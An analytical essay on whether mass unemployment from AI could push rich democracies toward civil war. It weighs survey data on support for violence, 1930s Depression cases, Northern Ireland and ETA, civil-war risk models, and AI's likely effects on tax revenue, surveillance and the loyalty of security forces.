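In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But worrying about unemployment is very different from supporting violence, and surveys often overestimate how many people support violence.

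Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) ran four survey experiments on 4,904 people for *Current research overstates American support for political violence*. The median earlier estimate was that 18.5% of Americans supported partisan violence. When the researchers asked about specific acts and accounted for inattentive respondents, the median fell to 2.9%.

Careless answers can greatly inflate survey estimates of support for violence because real support is rare. Suppose that 3% of people support violence, but 15% of respondents tick "yes" or "no" at random. The survey would record support from 3% of the attentive 85% and from half of the other 15%, or about 10% in total. Most of these apparent supporters would have answered at random.

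Even 2.9% of American adults would be nearly 8 million people. A civil war needs only a tiny fraction of that number as fighters, but hardly any sympathisers ever attack anyone, so a rich country could have many more of them than a war requires and still be at peace. A survey that found growing support for violence over AI would be worrying, but it would be weak evidence that anyone could organise it.

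### How far this is from a civil war

Nowrasteh (2026), in *Politically Motivated Killers*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, counted the people murdered in politically motivated attacks in the United States from 1975 to 2025. Of the 3,577 victims, 2,979 died in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 168 in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. All other attacks killed 430 people in 51 years, or about eight a year.

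Fearon and Laitin's minimum for a civil war is an average of 100 deaths a year. Political murder in the United States, excluding the two deadliest attacks, would have to become about twelve times as common to reach it. Even then, the killings would not be a civil war unless an organised group was fighting the state.

Nowrasteh found no upward trend in these killings. His study leaves out attacks in which nobody died, so the shooting in Indianapolis would not count, and it ends before the attacks of 2026. His figures are a good measure of how deadly political violence has been, but they give poor early warning because threats, arson and attempted murders could increase without changing them.

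His data also include an earlier campaign against technology. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to bring down industrial society and killed three people with bombs between 1985 and 1995. He avoided arrest for years because he had no accomplices who could inform on him. But working alone also kept his campaign small, and his manifesto did not lead to an armed movement.

### How scattered attacks could become an organised campaign

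Attacks can spread by imitation. Suppose each attack inspires an average of *r* others. If *r* is below 1, a single attack will lead to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) attacks, counting the first. That makes 2 attacks if *r* is 0.5, and 10 if it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the wave will usually keep growing until arrests, concessions or a loss of interest bring *r* below 1.

The Swing riots seem to have spread partly in this way, since parishes closer to the first riot had more unrest. Social media could now spread both ideas and methods much faster and over any distance. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from a research network on extremism, warns about the spread of such ideas. The shared instructions for disabling Flock cameras are an example of methods spreading too. A small rise in *r* could therefore turn a few incidents into a large wave,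 perhaps with little warning.

Rioters who copy one another are hard to stop at first because they don't need leaders, money or a plan, but they also have no way to concentrate their strength, hold territory or replace their losses. The Swing riots involved more than 3,000 incidents, and the army still defeated them. Some of the rioters may even have had military experience, since unrest was greater in parishes that had probably sent more men to the Napoleonic Wars.

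The incidents of 2026 are far from a civil war, even by Uppsala's low threshold, because a civil war needs an organised group fighting the state. The alleged attacker in San Francisco tried to organise by asking others to join his movement, but his targets were company executives and investors rather than the state. The Montreal vandals acted as a group, but they broke windows and did not fight the police.

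Several changes would make an organised campaign more likely:

- **The attackers blame the government.** Displaced workers who decide that politicians are protecting AI companies may begin to treat police and officials as the enemy. The shooting at Gibson's house suggests that this can happen locally.
- **A group survives its first arrests.** It would need new leaders, a steady source of money and somewhere to hide. A few displaced professionals could help with the first two, but a city full of cameras and potential informers is a difficult place for the third.
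- **Peaceful groups stop condemning violence.** They are more likely to do this if they keep losing, or if they come to think that votes no longer matter.
- **The government punishes peaceful opponents along with violent ones.** Repression of this kind helped turn the African National Congress to violence.

The last of these depends more on the state than on the attackers. Federal prosecutors said they would treat the San Francisco attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the suspect wanted to change public policy. Nowrasteh is more worried about a broader measure, a 2025 presidential memorandum that he says directed counterterrorism agencies towards domestic groups, with a thinly veiled focus on the left. He argues that there have been too few killings to justify it. A broad crackdown could deter potential attackers, but it could also convince people who had opposed AI peacefully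 that they had nothing to gain from staying peaceful.

*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines how new terrorist causes have emerged in the past and whether AI could become one. Terrorism over AI is much easier to imagine than a civil war over AI, because one person with a gun or a bottle of petrol can carry out an attack. Mass job loss could make many more people willing to do so. To start a civil war, some of them would also have to build an organisation that could survive in a rich country with a strong police force, and nobody involved in the attacks of 2026 appears to have come close to doing that.

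## How industrial democracies have fared under severe strain

About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, more than the 10–20% that Amodei warned AI could cause, but the United States did not have a civil war. Germany and Austria had similar unemployment and lost their democracies, but neither had a long civil war. Spain had one, although its unemployment was much lower.

| | Unemployment at or near its worst | Armed political organisations | The army | Outcome |
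|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 25% (1933) | Small extremist groups | Obeyed the government | A new government, by election |
| Germany | About 30% (1932) | Nazi SA (over 400,000 men); Communist and Social Democratic leagues | Stayed united and accepted Hitler | Dictatorship without civil war |
| Austria | About 26% (1933) | Social Democratic Schutzbund; right-wing Heimwehr | Stayed with the government | A few days' fighting in February 1934, with about 350 dead |
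| Spain | Roughly 10% (1936) | Socialist, anarchist, monarchist and fascist militias | Split | War from 1936 to 1939, with hundreds of thousands dead |

Countries measured unemployment differently in the 1930s, and the Spanish figure misses many farm labourers who had work for only part of the year. Correcting for this would narrow the gap, but Spain's rate probably still wouldn't be the highest.

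### Four countries in the 1930s

The Bonus Army was the closest thing the United States has had to an army of the unemployed. In the summer of 1932, about 20,000 veterans of the First World War, many of them jobless, camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus due in 1945. They had military training, a shared grievance against the federal government and enough organisation to run a camp, so they had taken the first three steps from job loss towards civil war, but they did not take the fourth. Police shot two veterans dead, and soldiers then obeyed orders to drive out the rest with tear gas, even though the veterans had once served in the same army. That November, voters replaced President Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt, whose government hired millions of people for public works. Congress paid the bonus in 1936.

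Germany had the private armies that the United States lacked. The SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary wing, had four times as many men as the regular army, which the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000. Street fighting killed scores of people during the election campaign of July 1932. That month the national government deposed the Social Democratic government of Prussia, the largest German state, and the Social Democrats decided not to resist. Their leaders doubted that they could beat the army, or that a general strike, which had helped to defeat a right-wing coup in 1920, could work when some six million people were looking for jobs. In January 1933 President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor, so Hitler didn't need to rebel. His opponents were divided between Communists and Social Democrats, and no part of the army was on their side.

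Mass unemployment may therefore have made a German civil war less likely, because it weakened the people who might have fought for the republic. The outcome was far worse than most civil wars, since the dictatorship started a world war and murdered millions of people.

Austria's Social Democrats did fight. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss had stopped parliament from meeting in March 1933 and then banned the Schutzbund, the party's militia. When police searched for its weapons in Linz on 12 February 1934, the local militia opened fire, and the fighting spread to Vienna and other industrial towns. A call for a general strike largely failed, again partly because so many people needed work. The army shelled the housing estates where the militia held out, and the rising ended within days.

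Spain's civil war began with a coup in July 1936, when a group of generals tried to overthrow the left-wing government elected in February. Poverty and unemployment among farm workers had helped divide the country, as had disputes over the Church and regional autonomy. The coup succeeded in some garrisons and failed in others, including those in Madrid and Barcelona, so both sides had territory, trained soldiers and weapons from the start. German and Italian aircraft then helped carry the rebels' best troops from Morocco to the mainland.

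### What a divided army changes

Spain had seen an earlier rising in October 1934, when miners in the northern region of Asturias took up arms and occupied much of Oviedo, the regional capital. The army crushed them in about two weeks. Well over 1,000 people died. The miners' grievances were much the same as those that divided Spain in 1936, but in 1934 the army stayed together. The comparison is imperfect because the 1934 rising came from the left in one region, while the 1936 rising came from the right across the country.

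Fearon and Laitin describe rebels who start out weak, but officers who mutiny with their units already have soldiers, weapons and a chain of command. If nearly the whole army joins them, the government falls without a war, and if hardly anyone does, the coup collapses, so war is most likely when the army is divided between these extremes. In 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop Algerian independence, but most conscripts refused to follow them and the coup failed within days. Spain avoided a second civil war in 1981, when the king and most senior commanders opposed officers who had taken parliament hostage.

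The division among elites that Heath expects would therefore have to reach the armed forces. In his scenario, the people who lose their careers are lawyers and programmers, not military officers. They could raise money, run a political movement or try to win over officers, but they don't command troops themselves. Officers are more likely to take different sides when the country is already divided, though, so a split in the army may partly result from the same hatreds that keep the war going.

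### Where extremists gained votes

The Depression increased votes for extremists even in countries where it led to no fighting. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) studied support for parties that wanted to replace the whole system of government, using 171 elections in 28 countries. On average, these parties won less than 4% of the vote in the last election before the Depression and almost 11% in their best election after it began. In Germany, their share rose from about 13% in 1928 to almost 60% in November 1932.

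Germany was unusual. The fascist vote rose by less than 1.5 percentage points in countries that had been democracies before 1914. Even excluding Germany, it rose by more than 8 points in countries that had lost the First World War, compared with 2.5 points in countries that had not.

One bad year made little difference, but slow growth over three years or more helped fascists, especially in newer democracies. When De Bromhead and colleagues ran an additional regression to estimate the size of the effect, the coefficient on growth was −78.45 in newer democracies and −10.63 in older ones, about 86% smaller. Communist parties did not gain from slumps in the same way. The researchers attribute this partly to the Communists' decision in 1928 to treat social democrats as their main enemy, while fascists promised to intervene in the economy.

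Even in Germany, the slump explains only part of the rise in the fascist vote. The simplest version of the model links the fall in German growth between 1928 and 1932 to an increase of 4.7 percentage points in the fascist vote share, or 7.8 points after allowing for Germany's short history of democracy. The actual increase was about 40 points, or 19 if two other nationalist parties count as fascist throughout.

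These results are somewhat reassuring for today's rich countries, most of which have been democracies for far longer than the fourteen years Germany had been one by 1933. But the study measured GDP, so a period in which AI put people out of work while output grew would count as good times in its model.

### Spending cuts and unrest

How a government responds to a slump can matter more than the slump. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 of these events a year when public spending rose as a share of GDP, 2.7 when it fell by more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 when it fell by 5% or more. Tax increases made no clear difference.

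A slump could cause both the cuts and the unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth also predicted each country's cuts from its neighbours' cuts the year before. With this method, a cut of 2.5% of GDP led to 1.7 more events a year per 10 million people, compared with 0.16 in the simple regression. They suggest that governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble, which would hide the effect in ordinary comparisons. Fearon described the same problem for grievance. The tenfold difference is also a reason for caution, because neighbours' cuts only moderately well predicted a country's own (the F-statistic was between about 10 and 15).

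The link between cuts and unrest appeared only in democracies, perhaps because autocracies suppress protest. Cuts were linked mainly to riots, demonstrations and strikes. Attempted revolutions were much rarer, averaging about one per country every 18 years, and that average includes five in Germany in 1923 alone. A government that responded to AI job losses by cutting benefits could expect more unrest, but mostly of a kind that democracies have survived.

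### Greece and Spain after 2008

The best recent test of mass unemployment in rich democracies came after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 unemployment was about 27% in Greece and 26% in Spain, slightly above the US rate in 1933. Greece also made very deep spending cuts. In 2010 rioters in Athens set fire to a bank branch, killing three workers. Small armed groups planted bombs, and the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn won about 7% of the vote in 2012.

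No rebel army formed in Greece or Spain, and both countries' armed forces stayed out of politics. Greek voters elected a radical left-wing government in 2015, and Spanish protesters helped build a new party. Many people also had savings or relatives with pensions, or could work elsewhere in Europe, so unemployment did not cut them off from all income as it often had in the 1930s.

Together with the United States, Germany and Austria in the 1930s, this makes five cases in which about a quarter or more of workers were unemployed and no civil war with 1,000 deaths followed. Five cases prove very little, especially since these countries influenced one another and so are not independent tests. Even if they were independent and each had a 45% risk of civil war, there would be about a 5% chance that all five avoided it (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The true risk is probably far lower, but the evidence for that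 comes from the much larger studies of how civil wars start.

The cause of the one war is just as hard to establish. Spain in 1936 had a divided army, but it was also the poorest and most agricultural of the four countries, and its rebels received substantial foreign help. Any of these differences would fit the table equally well. The best reason to emphasise the army is that historians can trace, step by step, how its split led to war.

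### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland had the most serious armed conflict in a rich Western democracy since 1945. The conflict killed about 3,500 people between 1969 and 1998, in a population of about 1.5 million. Most Catholics were nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland, and most Protestants were unionists, who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom.

In Northern Ireland's 1971 census, 17.3% of Catholic men were unemployed, compared with 6.6% of Protestant men. Catholics were also less likely to have skilled or senior jobs, and some of the biggest employers, such as Belfast's shipyard, hired few of them. This was horizontal inequality (inequality between groups) in a rich country, and it gave Catholics a real grievance.

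But Catholics had been at a disadvantage for decades. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought an earlier campaign from 1956 to 1962, which failed partly because few Catholics supported it. The job gap cannot easily explain why a much larger campaign took hold ten years later.

Political exclusion and policing explain the timing better. Unionists had governed without a break since 1921. In the city of Londonderry, also called Derry, about 60% of voters were Catholic in the late 1960s, but the ward boundaries gave unionists 12 of the 20 council seats. The civil rights movement that emerged in those years wanted fair elections, housing and jobs. In October 1968, police attacked one of its marches in Derry with batons. Only about one police officer in ten was Catholic, and the part-time reserve was Protestant.

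After severe riots in August 1969, the British government sent troops into Northern Ireland, and many Catholics at first welcomed them as protection. The Provisional IRA formed that December. In August 1971 the authorities began to intern suspects without trial, and soldiers arrested about 340 people on the first day, nearly all of them Catholics and many on poor intelligence. The conflict killed about 30 people that year before internment began and about 140 afterward. In January 1972, soldiers shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Derry, and a fourteenth died later. Nearly 500 people died in 1972, the deadliest year of the conflict.

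Violence in Northern Ireland did not rise and fall with unemployment, as would be expected if unemployment had been the main cause. By the 1981 census, about 30% of Catholic men were unemployed, yet the conflict killed about 110 people that year, less than a quarter of the 1972 total. Unemployment may still have helped the IRA recruit, and the group had strong support in poor Catholic districts.

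For a group in a rich state, the IRA also had good opportunities to fight. Its members could escape across the Irish border, and in some districts few people would talk to the police. It got money from robbery and sympathisers abroad, and weapons from Libya. A few hundred active members could keep the campaign going against tens of thousands of soldiers and police. Britain's strength kept the conflict from growing, but ending it took a political settlement in 1998, which guaranteed nationalists a share of power and led to police reform.

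Workers displaced by AI would have no border to cross and few neighbourhoods of their own. A state could more easily repeat the reaction that helped turn a civil rights movement into an armed conflict in less than four years.

### The Basque Country and smaller campaigns

ETA, which wanted an independent Basque state, killed more than 800 people between 1968 and 2010. The Basque Country was one of Spain's richest regions, so poverty was not the reason. The dictator Francisco Franco had suppressed the Basque language and abolished self-government in most of the region, but ETA committed more than 90% of its killings after he died in 1975. The killings peaked around 1980, when Spanish democracy was new and the army's loyalty was in doubt.

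Basque steelworks and shipyards cut thousands of jobs, and by the mid-1980s unemployment in the region was above 20%. As in Northern Ireland, violence fell while unemployment rose, and the separatist group ETA killed fewer people in those years than it had around 1980. Spain had given the region its own parliament and police, and France, where ETA members had been able to hide, began to cooperate with Spain.

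These conflicts meet different definitions of civil war:

| | 1,000 deaths overall and 100 a year (Fearon and Laitin) | 1,000 battle deaths in twelve months (Correlates of War) | 25 battle deaths in a year (Uppsala) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1936–39 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Austria, February 1934 | No | No | Yes |
| Northern Ireland | Yes, narrowly (about 117 a year) | No | Yes, in many years |
| Basque Country | No | No | Only in the worst years |

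The two older conflicts predate both the Uppsala data and Fearon and Laitin's data, so the table applies those datasets' rules to events they don't cover.

Armed groups that claimed to fight for a social class killed far fewer people than the IRA and ETA did. West Germany's Red Army Faction killed just over 30 people in almost three decades, and Italy's Red Brigades killed fewer than 100. Both recruited educated people, as Heath's rebels would, but neither won over the workers it claimed to represent. The IRA and ETA had communities that would shelter them, which is partly why they lasted longer and killed more people.

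### Is the West already heading for civil war?

Some scholars think the United States or western Europe is close to civil war for reasons unrelated to AI. If they are right, job losses from AI would hit countries much less stable than their past suggests.

Barbara Walter, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, served on a CIA panel that forecast instability abroad. KPBS's *San Diego political expert details steps* (2025) quotes her naming partial democracy as the first of two big risk factors. The second is factionalism, in which parties form around race, religion or ethnicity and try to rule at other groups' expense. Rise to Peace's summary of her argument gives her estimate that partial democracies are three times as likely as full democracies to have a civil war. A year after the attack on the Capitol, she said in WNYC Studios' *A New Civil War in America?* that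 the United States had the risk factors. In a lecture described in UC San Diego's *America might not be a democracy for much longer*, she said that a second American civil war was no longer hypothetical.

Walter's ratings of democracy come from Polity, a project of the Center for Systemic Peace, which scores countries from −10 to +10. Scores from −5 to +5 count as part-democracy. The United States fell to +5 at the end of 2020, recovered to +8 in 2021 and dropped to 0 in January 2025. The Center cites the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity, and it now classes the president's power as "Unlimited Executive Authority". That classification is hard to reconcile with the many presidential orders that federal courts blocked in 2025. Polity lost its American government funding in 2020, and Pew Research Center leaves Polity's scores out of its charts because Polity no longer publishes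 annual updates. Still, Social Europe's *The United States Faces a Crisis It Once Diagnosed in Others* (2026) calls part-democracy an increasingly credible diagnosis.

Even if the diagnosis is right, it isn't clear how much it raises the risk. Tripling Fearon and Laitin's estimate for a rich country, 1% over ten years, gives 3%. Walter also estimates that just under 4% of countries with the risk factors have a civil war in any given year, which compounds to about 34% over ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰). The second figure is presumably so much higher because most countries with these factors have been poor. Few countries have been both rich and partly democratic (Singapore, which has been peaceful, is one), so there is little evidence about which figure is closer.

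#### Betz's forecast for Europe

David Betz, a professor of war at King's College London, applies Walter's 4% to western Europe. In *Civil War Comes to the West*, Betz (2023) accepts that researchers consider rich and stable states safe, but he argues that Western countries are losing the trust, shared identity and rising living standards that made them so. He thinks many white people see their group as losing status, which Walter calls "downgrading". This resembles the finding that ethnic groups are more likely to rebel after losing political power. Betz also thinks identity politics makes conflict "practically inevitable", and he expects rural groups to attack the gas, electricity and transport networks that cities depend on.

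Betz (2025), in *Civil War Comes to the West, Part II*, turns the 4% into a forecast in two steps:

- One country's risk over five years is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%.
- The chance of at least one war among ten such countries is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%.

The calculation is correct, but there is little reason to think that ten European countries face a 4% annual risk. Betz chooses them because "credible national political or academic figures" have warned of conflict there. The Ideas Letter's *All Betz Are Off* points out that these figures include the anti-immigration politicians Éric Zemmour, Viktor Orbán and Nigel Farage. Their warnings are poor evidence that a country has the conditions Walter studied. With the West's historical rate of about 0.17% a year, the same formula gives about 8% instead of 87%.

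Betz then assumes a 50% chance that a war would spread, and puts the chance of a war starting and spreading to all ten countries at about 60%. His own assumptions give about 44%, half of 87%. He also estimates that a British civil war could kill 23,300 people a year, by applying the death rate from Northern Ireland's worst year (1972, though he gives it as 1971) to all of Britain. This estimate is doubtful because the rest of the United Kingdom had the same government and army in 1972 but saw very little of the violence.

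No Western country has had a civil war since Betz's first essay in the summer of 2023. This is only weak evidence against him, because if ten countries each had a 4% risk a year, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance that all of them stayed at peace until now. City Journal reports that he puts the risk of civil war in the West within five years above 50%, a forecast that events could count against. He also said in an interview (Moos 2025, *David Betz*) that civil war is "inevitable in the long term", but he gave no date, so nothing could refute that claim.

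Betz is right that ethnic tension can turn violent in rich countries. In the summer of 2024, after a 17-year-old killed three girls in the English town of Southport, false rumours that he was a Muslim or had arrived by small boat led to riots. Rioters in Rotherham tried to burn a hotel that housed asylum seekers. But no rebel organisation was behind the riots, and they ended within days. A few saboteurs could also do great harm by attacking the infrastructure Betz worries about, which is hard to guard, but this would fall far short of a civil war.

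#### The replies and the latest warnings

In CSIS's *Is the United States Headed Toward a Civil War?* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and Joseph Young call the risk of a US civil war "negligible" and think sporadic attacks by lone gunmen are a greater danger. They think a civil war would probably require years of organised fighting, a major split high in the military, and either an economic collapse or a major authoritarian consolidation of power. They cite a 2023 survey in which only 5.7% of Americans strongly expected a civil war within a few years, and 3.8% strongly believed that the country needed one.

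If Polity's latest rating is even partly right, one of these conditions may be developing. The economy is also a less secure safeguard than Jensen and Young suggest, because they rely on its present strength, and the argument about AI is that this could change. But no organised group is fighting the American government, and no large part of the armed forces has broken with it. "Negligible" may be too confident for a forecast over decades, but it reasonably describes the risk in the year Jensen and Young wrote.

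Warnings in 2026 have mostly been about violence short of civil war. Kalmoe (2026), in *The Return of Political Violence*, finds that American political violence is far below the level of its worst periods, but that the trend resembles the start of those periods. Before the midterm elections in November, McCabe (2026), in *The Terrorism Threat to the 2026 Midterm Elections*, considered attacks possible because terrorists had targeted each of the past several elections. Nadler (2026), in *Die USA sind in einer neuen Ära des gewaltsamen Populismus*, reports that the political scientist Robert Pape predicted the most violent election of our lifetimes and said his institute's surveys showed that 100 million Americans support political violence. That is about 13 times the number implied by the experiments of Westwood and colleagues.

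Elections can still be dangerous if the losers have armed allies. *Elections as a Source of Violence* (Byman, 2026) concludes from American history that democracy depends on people's willingness to lose. Spain's left-wing parties won the February 1936 election, and five months later part of the army went to war against their government.

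## Would AI change the conditions that have kept rich states peaceful?

Nearly all the evidence about where civil wars start comes from a period when output, wages and tax revenue usually rose together, so researchers could use income per head to represent all three. AI could stop them from rising together, because a country might produce far more while its workers earn less.

The share of US output that goes to workers was steady for most of the twentieth century but has since fallen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts it at around 60% for over a century. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that it stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The latest official figure, for the second quarter of 2026, is 52.8%, the lowest yet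 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

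AI probably explains little of this decline so far. The decline began two decades before chatbots, and *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains predate AI. Average pay can also rise while workers' share of income falls. If the share drops from 62% to 52.8%, average pay still rises as long as output per person grows by more than about 17%, and American output per person has grown by much more than that since 2001. Wages have grown more slowly than output, but they have not fallen while output rose sharply, so there is almost no historical data on that case.

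### If wages fall while output rises

If AI doubled a country's output from $100 to $200 while total wages fell by a third, from $60 to $40, workers' share of output would drop from 60% to 20%. That is far more than the fall in the American share since 2001, though some writers imagine more extreme changes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, suggests that automating remote work alone, about 34% of today's job tasks, could double the economy or make it ten times as large. It also warns that AI labour could push wages below what people need to live on.

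Fearon and Laitin's model produces two very different estimates of how this would affect the risk of civil war. In the model, each extra $1,000 of annual income per head lowers the log odds of civil war by 0.344, and a country with $9,505 per head has a 1% risk over ten years.

If workers' income protects a rich country, because people with good wages don't join rebellions, then losing a third of it matters. That loss of $3,168 multiplies the odds of civil war by e^(0.344 × 3.168), or 2.97, and raises the ten-year risk to about 3%. If output protects the country instead, because output pays for the state, then doubling it reduces the risk. The extra $9,505 multiplies the odds by e^(−0.344 × 9.505), or 0.038, and the ten-year risk falls to about 0.04%.

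These figures illustrate the dispute and are not a forecast, and Fearon and Laitin's data cannot show which calculation is right. The gap between the answers also shrinks a great deal if income enters the model in logarithms, where the coefficient is −0.78:

| What protects the country | What AI does to it | Ten-year risk, income in dollars | Ten-year risk, income in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
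| (Before AI) | | 1% | 1% |
| Workers' income | Falls by a third | About 3% | About 1.4% |
| Output | Doubles | About 0.04% | About 0.6% |

Many rich countries also have incomes well above $9,505 a head in 1985 dollars, and there are hardly any wars at those incomes to check the formula against. For a country with an income of $20,000 a head, the dollar version of the formula gives a ten-year risk of about 0.03%. If income fell by a third, the risk would be ten times higher but still below 0.3%.

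The reasons behind the link between income and peace should outlast the link itself. Whatever happens to wages, rebels will need money, people and somewhere to hide, so it is more useful to ask how AI would affect each of these than to put a new income figure into an old formula for predicting war.

Even that assumes AI won't change the world so much that the old questions stop making sense. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) distinguish experts who expect AI to replace much human work within a recognisable economy from those who expect far greater change. Some of the second group think the first country to build superintelligent AI will dominate all the others, and some think humanity will lose control of it. Studies of guerrilla wars since 1945 offer little evidence about either outcome, although Amadori and colleagues note that the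 country that built it first might still not be stable at home.

### Tax revenue and payments to the displaced

A government that relies on taxing wages might seem certain to lose money when wages fall, but it could easily gain. Suppose the invented country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $40 |
| Profits | $40 | $160 |
| Tax from wages | $18 | $12 |
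| Tax from profits | $6 | $24 |
| Total tax | $24 | $36 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 75% | 33% |

The government ends up with 50% more to spend on police, soldiers or benefits. It loses $6 in tax on wages, but profits grow by $120, so its total revenue rises if it collects more than 5% of the extra profits.

Collecting even that much may be difficult. Companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move. Taxes on companies provided only about 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so most governments would have to rely on them much more than they do now. The profits may also arise in another country. As Jedlička points out, the dominant AI systems come largely from the United States. A small European country could lose tax revenue from wages because of AI and have little claim on the profits that replaced those wages. Its state would become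 weaker just as more of its people needed help, which is the most dangerous combination in Fearon and Laitin's theory.

Where a government can tax the profits, it can afford to compensate workers. In the example, their take-home pay falls by $14, from $42 to $28, and the extra $12 of tax would cover most of that loss. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well through benefits or by owning stock, even as the share of output paid for human work approaches zero. They call this "relative disempowerment", in which people are comfortable but have less and less influence. In their "absolute" version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people cannot meet their basic needs even though the country looks rich.

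Regular payments could also make rebellion less attractive, as the trial with former fighters in Liberia suggested. But a government that can stop someone's only income has a good deal of power over that person, including whether they join a peaceful march.

### Recruits and the money to pay them

Lower wages would make fighters cheaper to hire. If a rebel group had to match a typical salary of $60,000, paying 2,000 fighters would cost $120 million a year. If AI cut that salary to $40,000, it would cost $80 million. The group would still have to raise that money, and pay for weapons, vehicles and safe houses as well. The government could also hire police more cheaply.

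AI might also reduce the number of people a rebellion needs, if software and machines could do some of the scouting, planning and attacking. A rebellion would then depend less on how cheaply it could recruit and more on how much money it had. Displaced workers would not have the profits from AI, and after a few years they would have little savings left.

A very rich company or family could still pay for an armed force. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that advanced AI could strengthen groups outside the state until the state loses its legitimacy. But the owners of AI would have the most to lose from a war, and it is hard to see why they would pay for a rebellion by workers whom their own products had displaced. They are more likely to spend money on lobbying or private security.

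Concentrated wealth could still give people a reason to fight for control of the government. Fearon and Laitin note that oil revenue makes control of the state more valuable. Taxes on AI could do the same, since whoever controlled the government would receive a large income without needing many people's cooperation. This would be a stronger motive for generals or ministers, who could seize power quickly, than for guerrillas, who would first have to survive for years.

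### Hiding from the state

Bullock and colleagues build on the argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society keep each other in check. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. The state could become a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to watch and control everyone, or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to people and organisations with powerful AI of their own.

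Better surveillance would hurt rebels more than almost anything else, because they start out weak and survive by hiding. In 1970, villagers could protect rebels from a patrol by keeping quiet, but that would not hide them from cameras, phone records and software that can search all of these at once. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put real pressure on the government.

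But finding 2,000 people in a large country is difficult even for a very accurate system. Suppose a country of 50 million adults has a system that flags 99% of rebels and only one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 1,980 rebels and about 50,000 innocent people, so 96% of the people on the list would be innocent. A careful police force could use the list to start investigations, but a government that arrested everyone on it would repeat the mistake of internment in Northern Ireland on a much larger scale, and could give the rebels more support than it took away.

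Small groups are also gaining new tools. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. They say the skills that have spread so far, such as using a drone under real conditions and avoiding countermeasures, came from people and not from AI. They expect AI help with planning to make terrorist attacks more frequent and more likely to succeed, but they think the practical difficulty of carrying out an attack limits its severity. They are least confident about whether AI could help armed groups coordinate, because it has no clear precedent.

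These judgements are about the direction of change, not its size, and they assume that such groups will get access to capable AI. The cartels are also an imperfect guide to what displaced workers might do. Drones made the cartels more dangerous, but they already had the money, territory and armed men that a new group would need. A new group in a rich country could use a cheap drone to kill a politician or damage a power station, but it would then have to avoid arrest by police who also had drones and AI.

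I think this evidence suggests that AI helps whichever side is already organised. If so, it would make rebellion harder in strong states and weaken the hold of states that are already weak.

### Soldiers and police who can refuse

Governments also depend on their soldiers and police, which Kulveit and colleagues say restrains them in two ways. A government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population that its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse an order.

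Such refusals have also mattered where no civil war followed. In October 1989, East German security forces held back from attacking some 70,000 demonstrators in Leipzig, and the regime fell within weeks. If the leaders in Berlin had directly controlled machines that could do the same job, the protesters would have had to rely on those leaders' reluctance to use them.

Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore make it easier for a government to crush a protest or a rebellion. It could also make a civil war that starts with a split in the army, as Spain's did, less likely, because a force that obeyed a single command could not split in the same way. But a country whose army, police and intelligence agencies each controlled their own machines could still divide, perhaps more suddenly than before, because a commander would no longer have to persuade thousands of men to follow him.

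The same change would make coups easier. A general who wants to take power today needs the cooperation of many officers, any of whom may refuse or inform on him. If a handful of people could direct the security forces, he would need only their cooperation. Armies still consist mainly of people, so this danger lies in the future. Governments could reduce it by requiring several independent officials to approve the use of force.

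### A state that needs its citizens less

Together, these changes in revenue and security raise a broader worry. States have needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed rulers to share power. A government that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had to offer its men something, such as the vote. South Korea and Taiwan followed this route even though they began as autocracies. They invested heavily in education and became democracies within about two generations.

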